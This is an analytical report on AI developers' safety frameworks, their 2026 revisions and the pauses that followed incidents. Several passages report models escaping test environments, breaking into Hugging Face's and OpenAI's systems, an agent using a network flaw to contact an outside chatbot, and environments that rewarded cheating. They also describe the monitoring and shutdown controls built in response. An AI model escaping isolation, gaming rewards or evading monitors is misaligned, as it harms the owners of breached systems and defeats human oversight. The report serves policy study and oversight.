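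In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. During the pauses it built filters that detect attempts to escape a test environment. By 31 August, both kinds of testing and most of the training had resumed, but some risky environments stayed off for further checks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already announced a pause of its own.

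Anthropic had also slowed some work before these incidents. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because faulty ones were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Some of the faulty environments rewarded models for cheating. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. In a separate security effort that spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

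These episodes count against the claim that a company will stop only if it has promised to. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept the kind of pause its old policy implied. Losing some training environments for a few weeks hurts a company far less than going years without a new model. After the February revision, Mowshowitz said he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and made an important sacrifice to do so. The summer's partial pauses don't clearly meet that test.

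The old policy might not have required the summer's pauses either. It had treated cyber operations as an ability to assess, never as a formal risk category, and GovAI found that Anthropic removed even those references in version 3.0 without explaining why. Anthropic cited no policy threshold when it described the pauses. So the first serious incidents to stop its work came from a danger for which neither policy had a threshold, as people who distrust early predictions might have expected.

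Waiting for better knowledge would not have helped much, though. In a later analysis, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It learned of the problem only after its models had entered other people's systems. A rule triggered by incidents would not have required Anthropic to predict which ability would matter. For example, the company could have promised to suspend the relevant training and testing whenever a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, and to resume only after an outside reviewer had examined the fixes. Instead, Anthropic itself decided what to stop and when to restart, and it was still planning an independent review by METR when it announced that most of the work had resumed.

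## How OpenAI's framework met the capabilities it had imagined

Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking when its models broke into other people's systems in 2026. OpenAI had written one in December 2023, well before any model came close to it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level for hacking. This is the clearest case so far of a model reaching a threshold its developer wrote years earlier, although OpenAI had reworded the threshold in the meantime.

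### The first version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which meant models that could copy themselves, escape the company's servers or do AI research unaided. In each category OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical.

OpenAI would rate every model twice, first without safeguards and tuned to bring out the worst it could do, then with safeguards in place. The company could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower, although work to make the model safer could continue regardless. So if a model was rated critical for cyberattacks without safeguards, OpenAI would have to lower the risk by one level to keep improving the model and by two levels to release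 it. Restricting the model to trusted customers could count towards that reduction.

The document also describes a hypothetical case much like Astra's. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, finds a better way to prompt its models and forecasts that one of them will be critical for cyberattacks within six months, when it finishes training. An internal Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree. OpenAI then stops training the model before it becomes critical, until safeguards bring the risk down to high. An outside auditor confirms that the safeguards work, if the company can find a qualified one.

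The framework bound OpenAI's managers only loosely. They could make decisions without the advisory group and approve changes to the framework, though the board could overrule them.

### The 2025 revision

OpenAI replaced the Beta in April 2025 with version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The main differences were these:

| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
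| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Remaining risk is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Remaining risk is high or lower | At critical, safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI halts until it has specified what they are |
| Careless rivals | No term | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |

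OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because it had not used them in running the process. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that they helped people compare models and think about how dangerous each one was. The limit on remaining risk was probably a bigger loss, because "Medium", though a rough label, was at least a stated maximum. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. He objects that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

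OpenAI dropped persuasion because it now tracked only severe harms, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said other policies would address persuasion, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, was unconvinced and pointed to the Beta's critical level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The definition may exclude milder kinds of persuasion, but a model like that could surely cause harm on that scale.

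The revision also made the critical level for cyberattacks easier to reach. In the Beta, a model qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires it to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal.

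That edit mattered because OpenAI's evidence about Astra concerned particular well-protected targets, and nobody could show that a model can break all software. Under the 2023 wording, a manager who wanted to release Astra without extra safeguards could have argued much more convincingly that it fell short of the threshold. OpenAI made this part of the rule stricter more than a year before it had a model that met the threshold, so there is little reason to suspect that it shaped the rule around a product.

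### The term on careless rivals

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in a category if another company develops or releases a system at the high or critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

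These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's clause of the same period, which let Anthropic act when a rival was "about to" cross a threshold. OpenAI would usually have to wait until the rival released its model before it could confirm anything. The duty to tell the public also fills a gap in METR's original proposal.

The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each company applies it only to its own change. Suppose a careless release creates 10 units of risk, and four other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 1 unit. Each can truthfully say it has added little, but together they have raised the total by 40%. The promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this either, since a company can easily keep it by being slightly more protective than a careless one.

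Version 2 also lets competitors' behaviour influence OpenAI's decisions without the special term being invoked. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' released models already pose. That part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this happens. OpenAI did not cite the special term when it explained its decisions about Astra in August and September 2026, so those decisions did not publicly test the term's conditions.

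### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI had already used the framework for biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the high level, it described how it was strengthening its safeguards and testing. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as having reached the high level for cyberattacks, a classification it made as a precaution.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that expert assessments and tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. The company imagined in the Beta had six months to prepare, but OpenAI already had a model showing signs of the ability when it made this announcement. This suggests that forecasting dangerous abilities was harder than OpenAI had hoped when it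 wrote the Beta.

By 1 September OpenAI was sure enough to name Astra its first critical model. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

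A 2023 definition therefore described the ability well enough for people to test for it in 2026, so Leicht's worry that such conditions will be too vague to apply does not fit this case very well. The definition still left room for judgement, particularly over how many systems count as "many", but OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the framework once it had a critical model. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it named Astra. For critical models, version 2 also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. It can argue that it had specified the standard by writing those requirements.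 Outsiders can't easily check whether a particular training run met them because the published descriptions are too general.

### What OpenAI stopped

The framework was only one reason for the pauses. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August slowdown by both that incident and the new evidence about Astra. With a further halt in September, the main interruptions were these:

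| Work that OpenAI stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research with code or internet tools | Hugging Face incident | Gradually, under new controls |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Possible critical rating | As each piece of work met the standard |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Both | After two weeks |
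| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Both | 28 August |
| Training and testing of the most capable models | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | 1 October |

The stricter controls on Astra are the clearest effect of the threshold. Once OpenAI decided that the model might be critical, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whereas other strong models needed it only in reinforcement learning and testing. OpenAI also said on 1 September that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems, but it might well have done so without any framework.

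The monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that this would add roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored work, though not to the company's total computing. That was still a substantial amount for a company short of chips, and OpenAI accepted it before Astra had earned any revenue.

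OpenAI also restricted the release. It planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people working on defence. The ordinary version would refuse such requests more often. When OpenAI tested the models with requests meant to trick them into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and on investigating suspicious accounts. It judged these safeguards together sufficient for release less than four weeks after first raising the alarm.

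Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Twelve days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". Both descriptions are fair. The episode shows that a company will accept weeks of delay when it knows how to build the safeguards and can resume work soon. Anthropic, facing safeguards that might have taken years, had abandoned its duty to pause, and OpenAI has not yet faced that choice in public.

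*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, the month before the Astra decision. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Under the Beta, the team was supposed to run the tests, make the forecasts and send a monthly report to managers and the board, so disbanding it would matter a good deal.

### Where the danger arose

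The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test of hacking ability, before OpenAI had raised any alarm about Astra, which was not involved. Models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

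Version 2 was poorly suited to this case. It applied mainly to "deployments", such as frontier models that OpenAI planned to release and agents that substantially advanced the frontier, even if only staff used them. OpenAI could choose to cover a model still in development if the company forecast a severe risk. But a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and that wasn't a great advance over existing models, could easily fall outside the framework's normal tests.

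The required safeguards had a similar gap. For a model rated high for cyberattacks, version 2 required security controls during development, but it required protection against the model's own misbehaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test might not qualify. The framework also called for testing versions of a model that rarely refused requests, to see its full abilities. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it meant that people following the framework regularly ran capable models with some protections removed. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which were off because this was a test, would have prevented the break-in.

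OpenAI anticipated the danger. The Beta listed attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure among the reasons for its critical level, and required that a critical model not begin such attacks unless told to. Version 2 noted that a model rated high might bypass the company's isolation and monitoring if it could also act independently for long periods. But OpenAI attached the strongest duties to a higher level of ability and a later stage of a model's life.

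This finding is more awkward for supporters of early rules than a badly chosen threshold would be. A company can lower a threshold quickly, as OpenAI did in 2025. It is less likely to notice that its whole framework focuses on the wrong risks, because every required test can go well while problems develop elsewhere. OpenAI admitted in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. It also said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

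OpenAI learned where to put its safeguards largely from the incident rather than from three years of writing rules, as someone who prefers waiting could point out. But without the framework, OpenAI would have faced Astra a few weeks later with no agreed definition of a critical model and no stated duty to protect one during development. The old rule helped OpenAI decide how seriously to take Astra, even though it had done little to prevent the break-in.

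The September halt was a first test of the new controls. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August the company had said it expected staff to pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert had that priority, staff missed the target by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

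### The missing successor

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. As of late November, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, and its *Safety* page lists none among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November. In a separate document from May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit its legal duties, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

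OpenAI has described parts of what may replace the 2025 framework. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Under the 2025 framework, the strictest duties begin once tests or forecasts suggest that a model is dangerous. A safety-case requirement would make the company justify going ahead even if no test had indicated danger, so it would cover research models like the one in July. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

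OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes current practice in more detail. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. It trains frontier models without an internet connection. Staff who use a model at work may give it access to the internet and the company's messages and source code, so at that stage OpenAI depends more on filters and the model's good behaviour.

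This arrangement directly addresses the gap that the July incident exposed. But it mainly describes what OpenAI does, and a company can change its practice more quietly than it can break a promise. Outsiders will be able to do some checking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four organisations access to its internal systems, and that METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of its largest reinforcement-learning run. The article also says that California is suing OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", so a court may examine these practices too.

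On 30 November OpenAI also called for shared thresholds across the industry. Before crossing each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, starting with their ability to reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help companies compare models on a common scale, but it measures general ability, and two models with similar scores might differ greatly in how well they hack. Like training compute, it would presumably also miss much of what a model gains from reasoning for longer. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it, and would have to rely on them for most of what the 2023 definition did for Astra.

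## Whether revisions across the industry were learning or weakening

Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened some rules and loosened others, and they could usually give a respectable reason. But the case for revisable rules depends on how companies in general use the freedom to revise. A provisional rule is much better than no rule if companies mostly correct mistakes, but critics such as Habryka are right to discount the promises if companies mostly drop rules that have become inconvenient.

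The fullest attempt to count the changes is *Silent Revision* (2026), by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Only seven had issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

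### How the count works

A commitment, for Zhu, is any statement in which a company takes on a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and asked whether the change between them was material. A material change had to alter at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
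- who has to act;
- how strong the obligation is;
- what the company discloses;
- what follows from a test result.

Zhu did not count rewording at the same strength as a material change. Zhu then classed each materially changed commitment as strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, with "relocated" meaning that it remained only in another document or in a list of recommendations. Zhu classed commitments with no predecessor as added. When a revision tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, Zhu classed the commitment as weakened.

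Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers learn that the timing changed but not that the discussions may become half as frequent, so Zhu calls this change partly announced. It would have counted as announced if Microsoft had also said that the discussions could become less frequent, and as silent if Microsoft hadn't mentioned the timing at all.

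Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes, and those eight contained 392 material changes of all kinds. The companies did not fully identify 252 of these (64%), including 118 (30%) that they did not mention at all. They failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

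The table adds up Zhu's figures by company.

| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
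| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

(The rows contain one strengthening more than the total of 306 allows. The discrepancy is in the paper and makes no difference to the result.)

Publishing a long explanation did not ensure that a company identified all its changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. A redline is a copy of the text with every edit marked. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision in the study.

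### What the 75% leaves out

The 75% figure covers only existing commitments that changed, so it is easily misread as meaning that three quarters of all changes were weakenings. Companies also added 173 commitments. Including those, there were about 480 material changes, of which 48% were weakenings, as calculated from Zhu's table. Not every addition is a strengthening, however, because Zhu counts sentences that say only what a company "may" do. A new promise to publish a report also does not replace a lost promise to hold a model back.

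It also omits the commitments that companies left alone. The older versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment once for each revision of its framework. Of these, about 43% did not materially change, 43% were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, and 14% were strengthened. That is a lot of loosening for documents only a year or two old, but most revisions didn't strip the framework of its commitments.

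Every change also counts equally. Anthropic's decision to drop its general duty to pause counts as one or two of the 56 weakenings in that revision, and Microsoft's less frequent review counts as one. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings, partly because its policy started with so many commitments. The share of weakenings falls to 67% if Anthropic is excluded, and to 70% if changes that moved in both directions are excluded instead. The tendency to weaken commitments therefore does not depend on one company or one coding rule.

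Language models did most of the coding, which is a bigger problem for some results than for others. Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, produced the first set of codes. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 individually, spot-checked the rest, and later re-examined every code that came out differently in a repeat run. No second person coded anything independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, their codes closely matched Zhu's on the direction of change, but much less on whether the company had announced it. The lenient estimate of silence fell from 53% to 30% after the re-examination, so that estimate deserves little trust. The strict estimate barely moved, from 67% to 64%.

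The gap between 70% and 52% is less reliable than it looks. On the lenient reading, it shrinks to 33% against 30%, because companies mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as the subject of a strengthening but less often made clear which way a weakened rule had moved. Google DeepMind also accounts for much of the gap. It fully identified none of its 23 weakenings but failed to fully identify only 6 of its 17 strengthenings. For the other five companies, the figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, a small difference given that they made only 37 strengthenings.

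Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and suggests that changelog writers may just be proud of the new parts. That seems a fair reading of most of the evidence, because companies were bad at reporting changes of every kind.

The main difficulty is that a weaker rule can be a better one. In 2024 Naver aimed to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact, and Zhu counts the change as a weakening. The old terms closely resemble those in Anthropic's first policy, which Anthropic dropped in October 2024 after finding that frequent tests got in the way of good ones. Naver may well have been right to drop its terms too, but that depends on whether the new tests catch more danger than the old ones did, which counting obligations can't show.

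### How strong were the rules to begin with?

Counting changes is also a poor way to judge the quality of what changed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for firm, specific commitments than for statements of what a company might consider.

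Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores rate published documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

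On these scores, most companies had not bound themselves very tightly in the first place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises Microsoft's framework, for example, as letting the company deploy a model rated low or medium under its ordinary programme, while a model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigations. That leaves Microsoft a lot of room, because a company can satisfy "further review" in many ways.

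The best existing provisions would score 75% on risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, but the median company scored only 20%. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, even the best provisions would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy good governance from banks and nuclear operators today, but that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

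If that is right, it matters what kind of rule a company loosens. A company that rewrites a capability threshold can plausibly say it has learned something, since the science is so young. It's harder to see what discovery about AI would lead a company to stop naming the committees that review its decisions, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 when it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". DeepMind may only have reorganised its committees. But companies were worse at identifying governance changes than any other kind, and did not fully identify 78% of them.

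This scoring method is biased because a company loses points for replacing a precise but foolish rule with a vague but workable one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some loosened commitments may reflect learning, and that a company may improve its practice while simplifying the published text. But they complain that outsiders cannot easily tell when this has happened without a changelog and reasons for the changes.

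### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research is Zhu's best-known example of a rule that no longer includes a number. The February 2025 version applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Since September 2025 the threshold has applied to a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in their announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

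The missing "2x" is probably the least important of these edits, since it was only an example and Zhu's coding rules usually count the loss of an example as immaterial. The change of baseline matters more, because once AI progress has been fast for several years, those years become part of the historical baseline. The loss of "can" matters most, because the new threshold, read literally, does not cover a model that could double the pace of research but that nobody has yet put to work. Google DeepMind softens this by setting separate alert thresholds, meant to warn staff before a model reaches the actual threshold.

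Google DeepMind may have had a good reason for these changes. Anthropic had great trouble defining a doubling of AI progress, and Google DeepMind may have concluded that nobody could measure one, but it has not said so. Flynn and colleagues write that the new version reflects lessons from implementing earlier ones, but they don't list the lessons.

Under the same revision, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), staff may also treat competitors' release of similarly capable models with few safeguards as a sign that releasing another adds little risk. But the company also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research.

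The company's next revision, in April 2026, leaned the other way, strengthening ten existing commitments, weakening six and adding eleven. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduces lower "tracked" levels, at which the company starts to assess and reduce risks that are significant but not yet severe. For models that cross its misuse thresholds, it also recommends a new security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. Staff may still accept weaker security if rivals protect similar models no better. The revision did not restore the number that had been removed from the research threshold.

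How one judges Meta's April 2026 revision depends heavily on whether one counts additions. Meta added 57 commitments, a third of all those in the study, and strengthened slightly more of its existing ones than it weakened. Yet it also changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which sounds like a serious retreat. Meta disclosed this in its change log.

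The full wording makes the change less clear-cut. The old rule also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so Meta presumably meant to release such a model once the risk was that low. The new rule allows outside release only with strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate. Zhu codes the change as a weakening but flags it as moving in both directions. Someone could reasonably argue that Meta mainly wrote down what it would have done anyway and raised the standard of proof.

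Meta made a smaller but more worrying edit in March 2025, when it replaced the published file of its framework without changing the version number. The new file narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that matched the most capable ones without exceeding them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, but only Meta's had material changes. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spellings. The main count of 710 commitments excludes these edits.

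xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In its February 2025 draft it committed itself to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" show qualified outside teams unredacted versions of what it publishes. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately about certain dangers also became something the company may do. In June 2026 xAI removed a numerical condition for deploying a model, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK, and substituted general language about acceptable risk. A limit that permits dishonesty almost half the time was not much of a safeguard, so the public may have lost little apart from the ability to check.

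Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company thought these changes through. It also did not explain the 23 commitments it strengthened over the same four revisions, which suggests carelessness about explaining itself at least as much as an effort to hide unfavorable changes.

### Telling learning from weakening

When a company loosens a rule and says experience showed it was too strict, outsiders can examine that explanation, and Stelling and colleagues rightly treat Anthropic's long public account of its 2026 revision as better than silence. But it is easy to find a reason for a decision already made, so the explanation would be far more convincing if the company had written down beforehand what would lead it to change the rule. Anthropic, for instance, later found that quarterly testing left its staff no time to improve the tests. If it had said in 2023 that it would test less often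 in that case, the change would have looked like the result of an experiment.

Companies also have to give reasons for particular changes. If a company explains a revision in general terms, as Google DeepMind did, readers cannot tell which lesson led to which edit. Companies could fix this with little effort by listing every material change, with the reason for it and whether it makes the rules stricter or looser. Zhu recommends such a list but does not insist on a reason for each change.

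The timing of revisions is a second kind of evidence. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds on hacking tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. They had appeared only in a draft, and xAI may have had other reasons to think them badly chosen. Even so, when a company deletes a limit the month after its model exceeds it, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the model's results prompted the deletion. Anthropic raised a similar but milder suspicion when it narrowed its level 3 security standard just before the standard took effect.

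Zhu dates every version but doesn't compare the dates with model launches. Someone should, although a simple comparison could mislead because companies now release models so often that almost any revision will fall near a launch. Knowing whether a loosened rule applied to a model already in testing would be more informative, but outsiders often cannot find that out.

The third kind of evidence is whether a company tightens its rules as readily as it loosens them. Even a company equally ready to do both might loosen more often. If companies sensibly began with rules that were too strict, as the biologists did after Asilomar, most changes based on honest learning would loosen them. The 75% figure alone therefore cannot show whether companies were learning or weakening their rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the changes made because of honest learning loosen a rule, as do 90%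 of those made because of commercial pressure. An equal mix of the two would produce 75%. But if 75% of the changes made because of honest learning loosen a rule, learning alone could explain the figure.

Whether revisions were learning or weakening depends on how companies behave when the evidence points towards more caution. Models became much more dangerous between 2024 and 2026, so there should be plenty of cases to examine. OpenAI lowered the threshold for its critical hacking level before it had a model near it, and Google DeepMind began to track less extreme risks in 2026. Both changes count in favour of learning. However, some tightening demands little of a company. A company that adds reporting duties while relaxing its conditions for release has become more open but less willing to wait. Zhu has published the coding sheet, which records what each change affected, so other researchers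 could separate the changes that slowed a company down or reduced its revenue from those that only added paperwork.

By these standards, xAI has the weakest claim to have been learning, because it gave no reasons for its revisions and removed thresholds that its own model had just passed. Google DeepMind has tightened rules as well as loosened them, but it explained the loosening badly. In 2026 Meta reported its most prominent change candidly, but a year earlier it had narrowed the scope of its framework without giving it a new version number. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has published reasons detailed enough to show that it loosened a rule because it had learned the rule was wrong.

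## Whether companies keep voluntary promises when rivals do not

Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its general duty to pause. How much competition undermines a promise depends on what the rivals want and whether anyone can detect and punish a breach.

### What a promise can do to a rival

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between racing and being careful, which means holding a model back until its safeguards work. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

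| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would rather both be careful than both race. But A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same goes for B, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading AI companies.

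If A promises to be careful whatever happens, B races and A gets 1, its worst outcome. A can do better by promising to be careful only as long as B is. B then has to choose between 3 for being careful and 2 for racing. For this promise to work, A has to know what B is doing, and B has to believe that A won't race while B is careful, even though A would get 4 by doing so.

Karnofsky doubts that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because he expects some companies close behind the leaders to welcome a rival's pause. Such a company would rather have everyone race than have everyone be careful, perhaps because it is behind or thinks the dangers are exaggerated. Another company might be so worried about an accident that it would rather be careful alongside its rival than win by racing. The next table gives B's payoffs and best reply to A's promise in each case.

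| B's attitude | Both careful | B races alone | Both race | B careful alone | Reply to a firm promise | Reply to a matching promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Races | Is careful |
| Eager to race | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Races | Races |
| Afraid of an accident | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Is careful | Is careful |

A firm unilateral promise changes B's behaviour only if B fears an accident. The promise gives A a payoff of 3 if B is afraid and 1 otherwise, while racing gives A 2 either way. If A doesn't know B's attitude, and the payoffs measure amounts and not just an order of preference, the promise is worth making only when B is more likely than not to be afraid. A matching promise never leaves A with less than 2, provided A can see what B does.

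No promise by A will restrain a rival, B, that is eager to race, but a penalty could. If A is always careful, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter B. If A has promised to match B's choice, a penalty above 1 is enough, because B can no longer race alone. So a voluntary promise can make a smaller penalty effective, even when the promise achieves nothing by itself.

On these assumptions, Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's original promise was a poor way to influence rivals. But the tables include only the companies' interests. A company that paused alone might still protect the public or persuade a government that the danger is real. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts he could describe them well enough in advance to commit to it. He also thinks an offer to end the race without a winner is most credible when it comes from the leader,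 which gives a careful company a reason to stay ahead.

Anthropic's condition about having a significant lead and OpenAI's term about careless rivals already make some of their promises depend on competitors. Neither is quite a matching promise, because a rival would get little in return for being careful.

### A model of promises with penalties

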